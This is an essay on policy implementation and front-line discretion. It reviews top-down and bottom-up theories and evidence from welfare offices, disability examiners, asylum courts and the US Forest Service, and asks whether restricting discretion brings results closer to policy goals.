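Some writers asked what it would take to prevent all departures. In *The Limits of Administration* (1976), Christopher Hood described "perfect administration", which would need a single line of command, uniform rules, complete obedience, full information and enough time. In 1978 Lewis Gunn added conditions about the policy and its surroundings, including adequate resources, a correct theory of cause and effect, and few links between the two. No government meets all these conditions, so the lists are useful mainly for diagnosing what went wrong. Linder and Peters (1987), in *A Design Perspective on Policy Implementation*, praise Hood's analysis but complain that most such writing does little more than list what can go wrong.

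Paul Sabatier and Daniel Mazmanian proposed six conditions that a real government might meet:

- clear and consistent objectives
- a sound theory of how the policy will bring about change
- a legal structure that encourages people to comply
- committed and skilful officials
- lasting support from interest groups and politicians
- no social or economic upheaval that undermines the policy

They accepted that leaders can't control front-line workers tightly, but thought leaders could keep them within acceptable bounds. California's coastal commissions, for example, protected scenic views better than they provided public access to beaches. The commissions had all the legal authority they needed to protect views, but providing access required cooperation from at least half a dozen other agencies.

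*Top-Down and Bottom-Up Approaches to Implementation Research* (Sabatier, 1986) reviewed 24 cases to which researchers had applied the six conditions. Sabatier warned readers to be sceptical because he was evaluating his own work, though he and Mazmanian had selected only seven of the cases. Support from the agency in charge was probably the most consistently important condition. Clear objectives were the only condition that had not proved important in many cases. Sabatier called his earlier emphasis on them a mistake, because very few programmes had them even after a decade. He suggested judging a programme by whether it stays within an acceptable range on each of its aims. Norway's regional colleges, for example, had to serve local students and local research while also meeting national academic standards. After ten years they were excellent at very few of these but satisfactory at all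 of them.

The top-down view also rests on a democratic argument. Linder and Peters say that voters elect people to make policy, and that officials who dislike the result can stand at the next election. They quote an example from Hogwood and Gunn, in which a Home Secretary wants better relations between the police and black youths, but officers on the street are openly racist. Few people would call the officers' behaviour a useful local adaptation. On the democratic argument, a departure is a defect even if the official's own policy would have worked better, because voters did not elect her to make policy.

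### The view from the front desk

Richard Elmore, who studied education policy, proposed designing policies from the bottom up, a method he called backward mapping. The designer starts with the behaviour that makes a policy necessary, asks what the people closest to it could do and what they would need, and then repeats these questions at each level above.

In the benefits office, the designer might start with a man no warehouse will hire because of his bad back. A caseworker could phone employers who have lighter work, but that would take an hour instead of ten minutes. Her supervisor could free that hour by cancelling weekly meetings with claimants who will find jobs without help. The department would have to allow this, and the minister might only have to defend it in Parliament. This policy would conflict with an order to see every claimant weekly, although both aim to get people into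 work.

Elmore used the phrase "noble lie" for the belief that policymakers control how policies are carried out. CRPE's *The Noble Lie of Evidence-Based Turnaround Strategies* applies the phrase to US states that take over failing schools or districts. These takeovers have had inconsistent results even where states used similar approaches, as Elmore would have expected.

Benny Hjern, David Porter and their colleagues in Berlin turned the bottom-up view into a research method. To study help for small firms, they drew a random sample of firms, asked managers about their worst problems and whom they had contacted, and then followed the contacts upwards. Because they did not start from a government programme, they could find that a programme had little effect. Kenneth Hanf's bottom-up study of Dutch pollution control found that energy policy and the price of alternative fuels affected what firms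 did more than the pollution programmes did. Hjern's group concluded that the success of Swedish job training depended far more on the skills of particular local people than on the efforts of central officials.

Aaron Wildavsky also moved away from the top-down position of his Oakland book. In *Implementation as Evolution* (1979), he and Giandomenico Majone treated policy as changing while people carry it out. Hill and Hupe suggest that Majone's experience of Italy, where laws are rigid and officials apply them flexibly, led Majone and Wildavsky to doubt the top-down model. Linder and Peters object that the evolutionary view makes every policy a success by definition, because whatever officials do becomes the policy.

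### Four kinds of policy

The debate gave practitioners little usable advice. O'Toole (1986), in *Policy Recommendations for Multi-Actor Implementation*, found few well-developed recommendations in the field and several that contradicted one another, partly because researchers disagreed about values. Sabatier recommended the top-down approach where one public programme dominates, and the bottom-up approach where many public and private bodies share the work, as in job training.

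In 1995 Richard Matland proposed sorting policies by how ambiguous they are and how much conflict they cause. This gives four types, and a different factor mainly decides the outcome of each. Most of the orders in the table are invented.

| Type | Ambiguity | Conflict | What mainly decides the outcome | Example from the benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Low | Low | Resources | "See each claimant weekly for 13 weeks", and staff approve |
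| Political | Low | High | Power | "Stop the benefit of anyone who misses two meetings", and many staff object |
| Experimental | High | Low | Local conditions | "Move claimants into work", and everybody is in favour |
| Symbolic | High | High | Strength of local coalitions | "Move claimants into suitable work", and employers and charities disagree about what is suitable |

The minister's original order was experimental, because it was vague and nobody opposed it. Under such an order, offices near a growing port would naturally act differently from offices in a declining mining town. The minister would learn more by comparing their results than by treating the differences as disobedience.

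If the department makes the order precise by requiring weekly meetings, and staff don't mind, carrying it out becomes an administrative task, and an office that misses half its meetings probably has too few caseworkers. If staff think the order is cruel, as they might with the rule about two missed meetings, extra caseworkers will not help much. The minister has to persuade staff, bargain with them, or monitor and penalise them, and the result depends on who has more power.

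An order can also be both vague and contested. The strength of local coalitions then shapes the outcome, according to Zahariadis and Exadaktylos's study of Greek higher education, quoted in *Political Implementation*. Employers in one town might persuade the benefits office that any job is suitable, while charities in another might persuade their office to let claimants wait for a better one. The minister could end this variation by defining "suitable", but would then have to fight openly with whichever side lost.

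Ambiguity and conflict are hard to separate in practice. Van Meter and Van Horn note that policymakers may leave standards vague on purpose so that the people who must carry them out will respond favourably. Vague wording may therefore conceal conflict, and making an order precise can turn an experimental policy into a political one. It is also circular to infer conflict from staff's failure to comply. To avoid this, a department could give fifty caseworkers the same ten cases before issuing an order, and ask what the order requires in each and whether they agree with it. Widely different readings would indicate ambiguity, while similar readings that most caseworkers disliked would indicate conflict.

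Sabatier later wrote that implementation theory had essentially stopped advancing in the late 1980s, and that attempts to revive it, including Matland's, did not appear to have succeeded. Matland's four types are still useful for deciding which cause to check first, but they do not predict how far the outcome will depart from the executive's goal.

### Local knowledge, prejudice and impossible orders

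The bottom-up writers were right that front-line staff shape policy, but this doesn't show that staff should. Linder and Peters accuse these writers of turning a description into a recommendation. They also warn that designers who start from what existing organisations can easily do may choose the wrong policy. In their example, Medicare's designers made it a social insurance scheme partly because the government already knew how to run one. Such schemes often make patients pay part of the cost, which is a poor fit for older people who can't earn more when the charges rise. The government ran the programme without much difficulty, but Linder and Peters think it did not meet its users' needs.

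Researchers who interview front-line officials can also miss what leaders have already done. Sabatier points out that the drafters of California's coastal law divided the power of appointment between state and local governments in order to get officials who cared about the environment. A bottom-up study of the coastal commissions would have found that most officials did care, and might have concluded that local commitment explained the results.

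Some local adaptation is only prejudice or convenience. Van Meter and Van Horn cite Frederick Lazin's study of civil rights rules in US public housing, which found that the attitudes of local agencies and administrators were among the main factors in whether they complied. The administrators knew their towns well, but this did not make them enforce the rules. Officials rarely describe a departure as convenient, so it helps to check whether it follows local needs. An office that cancels meetings mostly for claimants who already have job interviews is probably adapting, but one that cancels them mostly on Friday afternoons probably isn't. More freedom may not produce good adaptation even where staff want to adapt well. *Where's the Up in Bottom-Up Reform* (Honig 2004) describes reforms that were meant to give American schools more discretion but often disappointed, which scholars blamed on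 the schools' limited capacity and weak support from their district offices.

The top-down view is less convincing when officials cannot lawfully or practically carry out an order. President Lyndon Johnson wanted to build new communities on surplus federal land in American cities, and assumed that the land would be cheap. Martha Derthick, whose study Van Meter and Van Horn summarise, found that federal officials faced insurmountable legal barriers when they tried to sell the land cheaply. It would be strange to blame them for departing from a clear presidential goal when they were obeying the law.

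The democratic argument is also weaker where elected politicians have not decided the question, or where elected bodies disagree. A vote for a minister who promised more jobs doesn't show what the voters wanted done about a late bus. The English councillors who agreed to tighter rules for social care were also elected, by their own voters.

### The goal, the law and the result

Whether a departure is a failure depends on the standard we judge it by. The most useful standards are the stated goal, the law, and the result for citizens. Each needs different evidence, and an official can meet one while failing another.

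Officials are hard to judge by a stated goal if their leaders said little about it. At most, we can ask whether the officials acted in ways the leaders would plausibly have accepted.

The law, including the statute, the required procedures and the constitution, limits executives as well as their staff, so an official who refuses an unlawful order may be protecting the public. But Christopher Simon points out in *Policy Implementation* that a statute may itself conflict with constitutional principles or accepted ethical standards, and that an agency can comply with it without being effective.

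To judge how a policy affects citizens, we need to know what would have happened without it and to count any unintended harm. Linder and Peters describe welfare programmes that pay the right people the right amounts but have eligibility rules that may damage families. Such a programme achieves its goal and its officials do what the law requires, but citizens could still be worse off overall.

Another possible standard is the approval of the worker's profession. Hupe notes that words such as "compliance" and "deviation" belong to hierarchical views of discretion, whereas people who take a sociological view judge a worker as a professional, by the standards of her occupation. These standards can be good evidence about what helps people, but colleagues can also share a shortcut or a prejudice.

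Suppose a statute stops the benefit of anyone who misses two meetings, and a caseworker quietly excuses a man who was in hospital. She has broken the law and departed from the stated goal, but the man is better off. If she tells nobody, the next man in hospital may lose his benefit, whereas reporting the problem would let the department ask Parliament for an exception that covers everyone. Local knowledge can correct a policy only if it reaches someone who can change the policy. *Improving Policy Implementation through Collaborative Policymaking* recommends that policy designers work on the design with the people who will deliver the policy and its potential users. In this case, they might have seen the need for a hospital exception before the rule took effect.

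Judgements about whether a programme has failed can also change with time. Sabatier noted that most implementation studies covered only four to six years. Researchers first regarded both the Title I programme and France's new technology institutes as failures, but judged them more favourably after about ten years. Early evaluations of Title I found serious problems, and its supporters used these findings to strengthen the law. The French institutes had fallen short of their projected enrolments, but looked better once their supporters had learned more about how students choose where to study.

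## How far does practice depart from policy?

Officials' files are a poor guide to how far they depart from a policy. In the late 1990s, welfare caseworkers in Chicago had to assess each client's needs and plan services to match, while supervisors monitored their processing figures. Brodkin, in *Street-Level Organizations and the "Real World" of Workfare*, describes a caseworker who saved time by preparing her assessments before she met the clients. An auditor would have found a completed assessment in every file, but Brodkin learned how the work was done by watching interviews and following caseworkers through their days in three offices from 1999 to 2001.

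Observation is slow, so researchers have also read the records of appeals and compared officials who handle similar cases. They can also run experiments by sending officials requests that differ in a single detail. These methods don't all measure the same thing, and only some show who is departing from the policy.

### Conversations in California

In the early 1990s, California let welfare recipients keep more of what they earned without losing their benefits. The reform, known as Work Pays, could encourage people to take jobs only if they knew about it, so it depended partly on caseworkers to tell them. Meyers, Glaser and MacDonald observed meetings between caseworkers and clients for *On the front lines of welfare delivery* (1998) and concluded that caseworkers had not fully carried out the reform. The meetings were still mostly about processing claims and rationing scarce resources.

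*Conveying the Benefits of Employment* (Jewell and Glaser, 2003) gives more detail about the same project. Researchers worked in four counties between 1993 and 1997, and in the last two summers they visited 26 offices and did 152 interviews. Caseworkers hardly mentioned the new rules, even after state and county agencies had promoted them aggressively for five years. A worker typically had more than 200 cases. After a client's application, the law required only one meeting a year, and the researchers often saw workers hold six or seven of these in a row, none longer than five minutes. At that rate, a worker would spend less than 17 hours a year face to face with 200 clients.

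This is good evidence of a departure, because observers could tell what workers left out. The workers also knew they were being watched, which would probably make them mention the policy more often than usual. But four counties in one state cannot show how common the behaviour was elsewhere.

Other staff in these counties did talk about work. California ran a separate employment programme, in which specialists taught week-long courses on finding a job and then supported clients while they searched. These specialists saw the same people often and could encourage them individually. But existing recipients typically waited months or years to join, so for most of that time their only regular contact was with a caseworker who didn't mention jobs.

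### After the federal reform of 1996

In 1996 the US Congress replaced the national welfare programme with one that set time limits on aid and required states to penalise recipients who did not meet work requirements. This time the behaviour of front-line workers changed noticeably. *Changing Welfare Offices* (Lurie, 2001) reports that almost all offices used the application process to tell people they were now expected to work. Many states made applicants search for a job or attend a workshop before receiving any aid. *At the Front Lines of the Welfare System* (Lurie, 2006) analyses conversations between workers and clients in Georgia, Michigan, New York and Texas, and concludes that workers helped to reduce the number of families on welfare by requiring work activities, monitoring clients and looking for fraud.

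Workers in the later study, like those in California, left out a lot of information, although the two sets of findings seem to contradict each other. They rarely told clients that states ignored part of their earnings when calculating benefits, which is much the same information that Californian workers had failed to pass on. They also rarely mentioned a federal tax credit worth up to $4,000 a year to low-income working families. The table compares tasks from Lurie's 2001 account by whether a worker could finish a case without doing them.

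| Task | What workers did | Could the case go ahead without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Refer applicants to a job search or workshop | Made the referral, and had little or no power to exempt anyone | No, in states that required it before payment |
| Have the client sign an agreement about personal responsibility | Obtained the signature | No |
| Explain that agreement | Often gave little or no explanation | Yes |
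| Explain that clients could keep part of their earnings | Rarely did so | Yes |
| Mention the tax credit | Rarely did so | Yes |
| Refer clients to family planning services | Sometimes failed to, even when instructed | Yes |

Workers completed the steps required to authorise a payment and often skipped the rest. This would explain why California's reform had so little effect on conversations, because a caseworker could complete every form without mentioning the reform. Lurie did not test this explanation, and there are others. For example, front-line workers generally agreed that recipients should work, so they may have been glad to say so. The new law also stopped requiring states to let everyone apply, which gave offices a way to turn people away.

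Some offices went further than the law allowed. In New York City, when people first visited, workers discouraged them from applying for welfare and suggested that they ask relatives or charities for help. Because one form covered several programmes, these families also lost the chance to apply for food stamps and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Offices still had to offer both on the first visit, so workers broke the rules of those two programmes while pursuing the goal of reducing welfare use. A court ordered the city to redesign the process.

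Workers' priorities changed less than their behaviour. *The Implementation of Welfare Reform Policy* (2004), by Riccucci, Meyers and colleagues including Lurie, found that front-line staff still believed that determining eligibility was their agency's most important goal. That fits the pattern in the table, since a worker can make a compulsory referral without caring much about its purpose. The researchers also found that priorities varied with management and the division of responsibilities, and suggested that managers could redirect staff with clear signals, resources and incentives. But well-managed offices may differ from others in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove that better management would change priorities.

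### Sanctions that reached a hearing

Texas sanctioned parents who failed to take part in its work programme by cutting $78 from a grant of at most $208 for a family of three. Parents who disagreed could ask for a hearing, where both sides gave evidence and a hearing officer wrote a decision. For *Examining the Administration of Work Sanctions on the Frontlines*, Lens read 178 of these decisions from 2002, 109 from a mainly urban and suburban region and 69 from a rural one. Hearing officers reversed the agency in 48.6% of the urban cases and 49.2% of the rural ones.

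About 70% of the violations consisted of a single missed appointment. One office requested a sanction before a client who was running late could get there. Another client arrived two minutes late for a test, rescheduled it the same day, and had already taken it when her sanction notice came. In 30 of the cases, the agency sanctioned people who were working, studying or otherwise trying to comply, including a man who missed his appointment because he was driving a cab for 60 to 70 hours a week.

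Clients in Texas appealed only 2.9% of sanctions and won about half of those appeals, so the appeals alone don't show how many sanctions were mistaken. The error rate was about 1.5% if nobody else had a good case, but about 50% if the clients who did not appeal had equally good cases. Lens thinks the appeals are probably typical, since research on consumers suggests that a few complaints usually represent many unspoken ones, and welfare clients may fear retaliation or fail to spot a mistake. But people also have more reason to appeal when they expect to win. Lens cites a review in Tennessee that avoided this problem because independent reviewers examined all case closures. They found that caseworkers had applied sanctions improperly in 30% of cases.

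New York City's Office of the Public Advocate (2009) found that hearings rarely affirmed the city's decisions on cash aid. It noted, however, that the city's success rate depends on how one counts clients who don't turn up and cases that one side withdraws.

Hearings also miss some departures, because hearing officers mainly check whether a decision followed the rules. One client was sanctioned for missing an appointment while she was at work cleaning houses. Officers did not always reverse such sanctions, since the agency had followed its stated policy, even though the policy was meant to get people into work. Lens calls this goal displacement, in which staff pursue a rule or measure as if it were the goal it was meant to serve.

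In one rural case, representatives of both agencies involved testified for the client, though they said the rules gave them no choice but to sanction her. She had finished at the top of her class with perfect attendance, but her town had almost no jobs, and most entry-level work was on evening shifts that began after the buses had stopped. The hearing officer reversed the sanction. Elsewhere, staff were stricter than the rules. *Welfare and Work Sanctions* (2008), which combined hearing decisions with interviews of sanctioned recipients, found that workers overlooked a requirement to show that a client had broken the rules wilfully.

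### Similar claims, different examiners

If an office assigns cases in rotation, each official should receive roughly the same mix, so any large difference in their decisions must come from the officials themselves. Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013), in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, used this idea to study the US programme that pays workers who become too disabled to hold a job. They had records of 2.2 million applications that about 8,700 examiners decided in 2005 and 2006. Computers assigned nearly all new cases to the next examiner in line. The main exceptions were terminal illnesses and, in some offices, certain kinds of impairment that went to trainees, and the researchers could adjust for both.

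Examiners at the 1st percentile of generosity approved 17% of claims, and those at the 99th approved 64%. Part of this gap came from differences between offices and caseloads. After adjusting for these, Maestas and colleagues estimated that the first decision depended on the examiner for 60% of applicants. Many people who were refused later won on appeal or with a new application, so the first examiner affected the final outcome for only 23%. Another 57% would eventually have received benefits whoever first handled their claim, and 20% would never have received them.

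The 23% figure covers everyone whose result could differ between the strictest and the most generous examiner. Few examiners are that extreme. If the average examiner in each office had decided all of that office's claims, only about 2% of final outcomes would have been different.

Examiners can differ widely even when the total effect on decisions is small. Suppose ten examiners each decide 100 similar claims. Eight of them approve 35, one approves 10 and one approves 60. The highest and lowest approval rates are 50 percentage points apart, but making those two examiners behave like the others could change as few as 50 of the 1,000 decisions, or 5%. The gap matters a great deal to a claimant who draws the strict examiner, while the 5% is the relevant figure for a minister who wants to know how many claims turn out differently from the norm.

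Neither number shows which examiner is right. Maestas and colleagues say only that, for each of these applicants, at least one other examiner in the same office would have decided differently. Suppose two examiners receive equivalent claims, and one approves 30% while the other approves 40%. They would disagree about at least 10% of claims. If every claim has one correct answer, one of them is wrong each time they disagree, so their error rates add up to at least 10%. Either examiner could be making all the mistakes, or both could be making some.

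Approval rates can also hide disagreement. Two examiners who each approve 30% of claims could disagree about as many as 60% of them, if one approves only people with bad backs and the other only people with depression. Maestas and colleagues assume that a generous examiner would approve everyone a strict one would. They found some support for this assumption, because examiners who were generous about one type of impairment tended to be generous about others. If it is wrong, the decision probably depends on the examiner for more than 23% of applicants. This method also can't detect a mistake that all examiners make, because it wouldn't cause their decisions to differ.

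Earnings records can partly show whether examiners' decisions follow the law. The statute defines disability as being unable to do "substantial gainful activity", which the agency measures with an earnings threshold. Maestas and colleagues studied recipients whom another examiner could have refused. Without benefits, the share of this group earning above the threshold two years later would have been 19 percentage points higher. Generous examiners therefore seem to have approved some people who could support themselves. But most of the group would not have earned that much even without benefits, so strict examiners were probably refusing many people whom the law was meant to help. Earnings are an imperfect measure of ability to work, since a person who is able to work may not find a job.

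### Judges in the same building

Asylum decisions vary much more. In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) examined 140,000 decisions by 225 US immigration judges over four and a half years. Clerks assigned cases to judges at random. In the Miami court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. If the two judges had equivalent cases, they would have disagreed about at least 83% of them. One judge must be wrong in each disagreement, so their error rates would average more than 40%.

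Approval rates also varied widely among asylum officers, who hear many claims before they reach a judge. In one regional office, some officers approved no Chinese applicants, while others approved as many as 68%.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reached similar conclusions with different methods. GAO's *Asylum* (2016) used statistical controls to estimate a typical applicant's chance of success before different judges between 2007 and 2014. That chance varied by 47 percentage points for people who had first applied to the Department of Homeland Security, and by 57 points for those who first sought asylum in court. GAO could not control for the strength of each person's case. This is a bigger problem for comparisons between cities than for comparisons between judges in one court, if those judges receive cases at random. The New York court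 granted 66% of applications first made to the Department, and the courts in Omaha and Atlanta granted less than 5%, but their applicants may have had very different histories.

The gaps between judges' asylum grant rates have lasted. In 2016, TRAC, a nonpartisan research project that publishes court data, calculated the gap between the strictest and most generous judge in each of 48 courts. *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* reports a median gap of 56.8 percentage points. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) reports that judges' grant rates ranged from 4.8% to 97.1% in San Francisco and from 2.6% to 92.4% in New York City.

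Chance explains little of this. A judge who grants asylum half the time will usually grant between 40 and 60 of any 100 cases. Timing may explain more, because TRAC's rates cover six years in which asylum became much harder to get. A judge who decided mostly recent cases would look stricter than a colleague who decided mostly earlier ones, even if they would have agreed about every applicant. Some judges also hear more cases involving people who are detained or have no lawyer. The Miami comparison is more convincing than these extremes because it involves applicants of one nationality in one court.

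Since then, asylum denials have risen across the whole system. According to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), judges granted asylum to 771 people in June 2026 and denied 94% of cases. Immigration judges work for the executive, which can dismiss them. In fiscal years 2025 and 2026, 279 judges were fired or resigned, equal to about 38% of those employed at the end of fiscal 2024. Washington Examiner's *How Trump reshaped immigration court to crush asylum* reports that President Trump removed judges with high grant rates and sought to replace them with new permanent judges and temporary military ones.

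Judges who stayed also denied asylum more often. TRAC identified 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three-quarters of them denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, by an average of 33 percentage points. Fear of dismissal may be one reason, but policies and caseloads also changed, and grant rates had begun falling before Trump returned to office.

Judges' decisions can apparently shift a great deal when the executive has power over their jobs, but these figures don't show whether judges now follow the asylum statute more closely or less. When judges deny nearly everyone, their decisions can vary little from one judge to another, whether they are applying the law correctly or ignoring it.

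### Emails that differ only in the name

Experiments can show which way practice departs from policy if the policy is clear about what officials should do. Public offices are supposed to treat people equally whatever their race, so a researcher could email the same question to thousands of local offices, sign each email with a white-sounding or black-sounding name chosen at random, and compare the replies.

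Suppose the offices answer 72% of the emails from white-sounding names and 68% of those from black-sounding names. Because the researcher chose the names at random, the senders' circumstances or the quality of their questions could not explain the difference.

A four-point gap in reply rates would be much smaller than the gaps between asylum judges, but it would disadvantage the same group each time, whereas an asylum seeker may draw a generous judge or a strict one. If each office decided independently whether to answer, someone with a white-sounding name who had to write to five offices would have a 19% chance of hearing from all five, compared with about 15% for someone with a black-sounding name.

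Such an experiment could not identify the officials responsible, since an office that ignored one email may have been busy. It would also measure discrimination only in a courtesy that takes a few minutes. Officials might discriminate less when they decide on a benefit, because someone may review the decision, or they might discriminate more, because they have to judge whether the person deserves it.

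### How general is the divergence?

An average of the measurements above would probably overestimate how far officials depart from policy in general. Researchers have rarely chosen their cases to be typical. Brodkin picked welfare offices in areas of concentrated poverty and did not present them as representative. Scholars are also more likely to study an ambitious new reform than the routine payment of a pension, where few people expect staff to change anything. All the measurements come from the United States, and most concern poor people or migrants, who have limited means to complain.

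There is better evidence that the problem is widespread within American welfare offices. The two regions Lens studied had almost identical reversal rates despite their different settings. In an earlier comparison she cites, clients who appealed decisions on work rules won 52% of the time in Wisconsin, 53% in Texas and 77% in New York. The Californian workers and those Lurie studied worked under different laws but left out similar information.

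How far practice departs from policy depends heavily on the task. More than three-quarters of disability applicants would have had the same final result with any examiner, partly because appeals corrected many first decisions. Welfare workers reliably made the referrals required before a payment could go out. Departures were larger when staff had to volunteer information and nobody would notice if they left it out, or when a judge had to decide whether to believe a frightened person's story. Officials in all these settings had discretion and used it differently, but the evidence does not show that most policies fail at the front line.

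## Does restricting discretion bring results closer to the goal?

An executive who learns that staff are departing from a policy may want a longer manual and more supervision. The US Forest Service used both in the 1950s and became famous for field staff who did what headquarters wanted. Its rangers did so even though they worked far from their superiors and dealt constantly with companies that wanted to exploit the forests. Talking About Organizations' *Administrative Behavior in Public Sector* explains that the rangers could easily have come to care more about local people's wishes than about the agency's.

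### Rangers who did what headquarters wanted

In *The Forest Ranger*, Kaufman (1960) used a close study of five rangers to explain how the Forest Service stayed unified. He attributed this partly to the Forest Service Manual, which had grown from a volume that fitted in a shirt pocket into a set of loose-leaf binders. It covered forest fires, timber sales, staff discipline and even orders for office supplies. A ranger only had to decide which category a situation belonged to and follow the steps for it. Kaufman called these steps "preformed decisions" because the ranger's superiors had in effect already made them.

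The agency also had several ways to find out whether rangers followed the manual. Rangers filed reports and kept official diaries, inspectors visited them, and the public could appeal against their decisions. The agency also transferred rangers every two or three years, so a ranger who had departed from the manual knew that his successor might discover it. Together, such checks can catch most departures even if each one misses many. For example, if three independent checks each catch 40% of departures, only about 22% escape all three (0.6³).

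Detection probably mattered less than recruitment and training. The agency looked for men who had the skills to carry out its decisions and were willing to conform. According to the Forest History Society's *New Faces, Changing Values* (2018), its leaders were mostly white men from middle-class, rural and conservative families, and many staff had served in the armed forces. They had studied at one of 27 forestry schools, all of which emphasised timber production. Frequent transfers weakened their ties to any one district and strengthened their ties to the agency. A ranger could therefore decide alone, and headquarters could still predict most of his decisions. This is close to what Simon meant by training that works from the inside out. In *Let's Look Again*, Kaufman (2017) named Simon among the scholars who had prompted his study.

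The pressure to conform was hard on the staff. A forester who questioned how the agency did things risked a reputation as a troublemaker, and some supervisors deliberately ruled by fear. The agency even judged foresters' wives. One man's first efficiency report was excellent except for a complaint that his wife wasn't sociable. She worked in a hospital sixty miles away, so she had missed the teas given by the ranger's wife.

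This unity also harmed the public, because a unified agency makes the same mistake everywhere. The forestry schools had taught the rangers little besides timber, and in the mid-1960s an experienced forester was still telling recruits that professionals knew what was best for the public's land. By then many Americans wanted the forests managed for other purposes too. Tipple and Wellman (1991), in *Kaufman, Herbert Forest Ranger 30 Years Later*, describe how environmental laws and public involvement eventually opened up a relatively closed system.

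Kaufman had warned in his book that such a cohesive agency might adapt badly to change. Iverson (2017), in *Kaufman's Paradox*, quotes him saying in a 1990s talk that this kind of success "seemed to contain the seeds of its own ultimate undoing". Iverson was not a neutral observer, since he worked for the Forest Service as an economist for 29 years and helped found a group of employees who campaigned for environmental ethics. But Kaufman's original warning dates from 1960, when the agency's reputation was at its height.

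It is also unclear how much of the conformity came from the agency's methods. Kaufman chose an agency that already had an excellent reputation, and he had no comparison group. *Questioning Kaufman* (Fleischman 2017) compares it with India's forest departments and with the Forest Service of Fleischman's own time. Both had structures similar to the one Kaufman described but produced poorer results, which Fleischman attributes to political context, including corruption and how far the public agrees about an agency's goals. Kaufman replied that he had discussed political pressures, and that he had set out to explain how the agency carried out its policies, not to evaluate them. An executive who copies the manual and the transfers may therefore get much less obedience than the Forest Service did, and an agency can secure obedience while pursuing a goal the public no longer shares.

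### When rules and measures replace the goal

Staff who follow rules faithfully can still miss the goal. The term goal displacement comes from the sociologist Robert Merton, who described how this happens in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957). In his account, an organisation needs its officials to behave reliably, so it encourages a strong attachment to its rules. To be safe, it encourages a stronger attachment than the work requires, as an engineer makes a bridge stronger than necessary. Officials then come to value the rules for their own sake and forget what they were for. They apply the rules even to cases the rule-makers did not foresee.

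Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who piloted Admiral Richard Byrd's flight over the South Pole. In 1927 Balchen declared that he intended to become a US citizen, which required five years of continuous residence. The naturalisation bureau decided that his trip to Antarctica had interrupted his residence, although he had travelled on an American ship as a member of an American expedition. Merton treats this as rigid devotion to rules, but to count the expedition's base as American soil, the bureau would have had to take a position on a territorial claim, which was not its job. A rule that looks absurd in one case may still be useful because it stops junior officials from making foreign policy.

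Merton thought the same features that make a bureaucracy efficient in general make it inefficient in particular cases, so a few absurd cases don't show that a rule should be abolished. Suppose a rule decides 980 of 1,000 applications correctly. If officials could depart from it, they might correct 15 of the 20 mistakes but make 30 new ones, which would leave 965 correct decisions. Discretion would still be better if the rule's mistakes were much more serious than the new ones.

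He also explained why officials stick to rules even when nobody is watching. Officials who are promoted by seniority and have a secure pension are cautious because they have a lot to lose by breaking a rule and little to gain by helping an unusual client. Colleagues who expect to spend their careers together defend one another's interests. They also take pride in doing things the established way and resent changes that outsiders impose.

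A performance measure can displace a goal in the same way. The standard example is a public employment office that the sociologist Peter Blau studied. Martin, summarising a 1956 article by V. F. Ridgway, describes interviewers whose superiors judged them by how many interviews they held, so they hurried through the interviews and found jobs for very few applicants.

Ridgway also described investigators in a law enforcement agency who had to complete eight cases a month. Towards the end of each month they picked quick, easy cases to reach the quota, and left more urgent and difficult ones waiting. Suppose an investigator has 20 working days, an easy case takes one day and a hard one takes five. Without a quota she could finish four hard cases. To complete eight cases, she could do only three hard ones, along with five easy ones. If a hard case matters as much as ten easy ones, the quota reduces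 the value of her work by an eighth while doubling the number of cases she completes.

Adding more measures does not necessarily solve the problem. Ridgway pointed out that someone with several targets has to guess whether a gain on one is worth a loss on another. Combining the targets into a single score removes that guesswork, but when the US Air Force tried it, the score damaged morale and set crews against one another. Gaming, which means improving a figure without improving what it is supposed to measure, has also been found in more recent employment services. In 1997, the economists Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke reported evidence of it in a study of performance incentives for job training.

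### Dams and boreholes in Nigeria and Ghana

To find out whether autonomy works better on average, researchers need data on many organisations, some stricter than others, and a measure of results that the organisations did not produce themselves. *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (Rasul and Rogger, 2013) uses both to study Nigeria. It examines about 4,700 public projects from 2006 and 2007, mostly construction work such as boreholes, dams, buildings and roads. Independent teams of engineers and members of civil society assessed how much of each project the government had finished, and how well. They found that work had not started on 38% of the projects.

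The 63 federal organisations responsible for the projects varied in how they managed their staff. Rasul and Rogger surveyed about 4,100 officials and gave each organisation two scores. The first, for autonomy, was higher if officials at different levels could help shape policy and had flexibility in how they reached its goals. The second was higher if the organisation collected performance indicators, reviewed them, and rewarded staff for good ones.

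*Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, in a revised draft from 2014, found that organisations with one standard deviation more autonomy had an 18% higher completion rate, while those with one standard deviation more incentives and monitoring had a 14% lower rate. (If scores follow a bell curve, an organisation one standard deviation above average scores higher than about five-sixths of the others.) The estimates in the 2013 draft were somewhat smaller, at 14% and 12%. Project quality followed the same pattern.

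Incentives were associated with especially poor results on complicated projects. This fits the economic theory that staff who have several tasks will concentrate on the ones that earn rewards. For example, someone managing the construction of a dam might get a good score for ordering cement on time but nothing for settling a dispute with the farmers who own the site. Results were also worse where each junior official had a larger number of senior officials above him, perhaps because the senior officials wanted different things.

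The findings on autonomy fit theory less well. In economic models such as Aghion and Tirole's, delegation is most useful when staff are experts and the work is technical. But autonomy was no more strongly related to completion on complicated projects than on simple ones, and the relationship was weaker in organisations where more of the staff had degrees. It was stronger where more officials said they had seen corrupt practices, which is surprising because corruption is one of the main reasons governments give for restricting their staff. Rasul and Rogger suggest that autonomy may let senior managers avoid giving work to the most corrupt officials.

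These are correlations, and Rasul and Rogger (2018) describe them as associations in the published article. An organisation whose projects are failing may respond by monitoring its staff more closely, but Rasul and Rogger found no sign that completion rates affected management in this way. They also compared similar projects in different organisations, such as small dams built by the ministries of water, agriculture and environment, and reported that officials had no influence over their first posting. These checks make several alternative explanations less likely but can't exclude all of them. For example, a capable director might both trust her staff and get dams built, in which case a less capable director could not expect the same results from trusting his staff.

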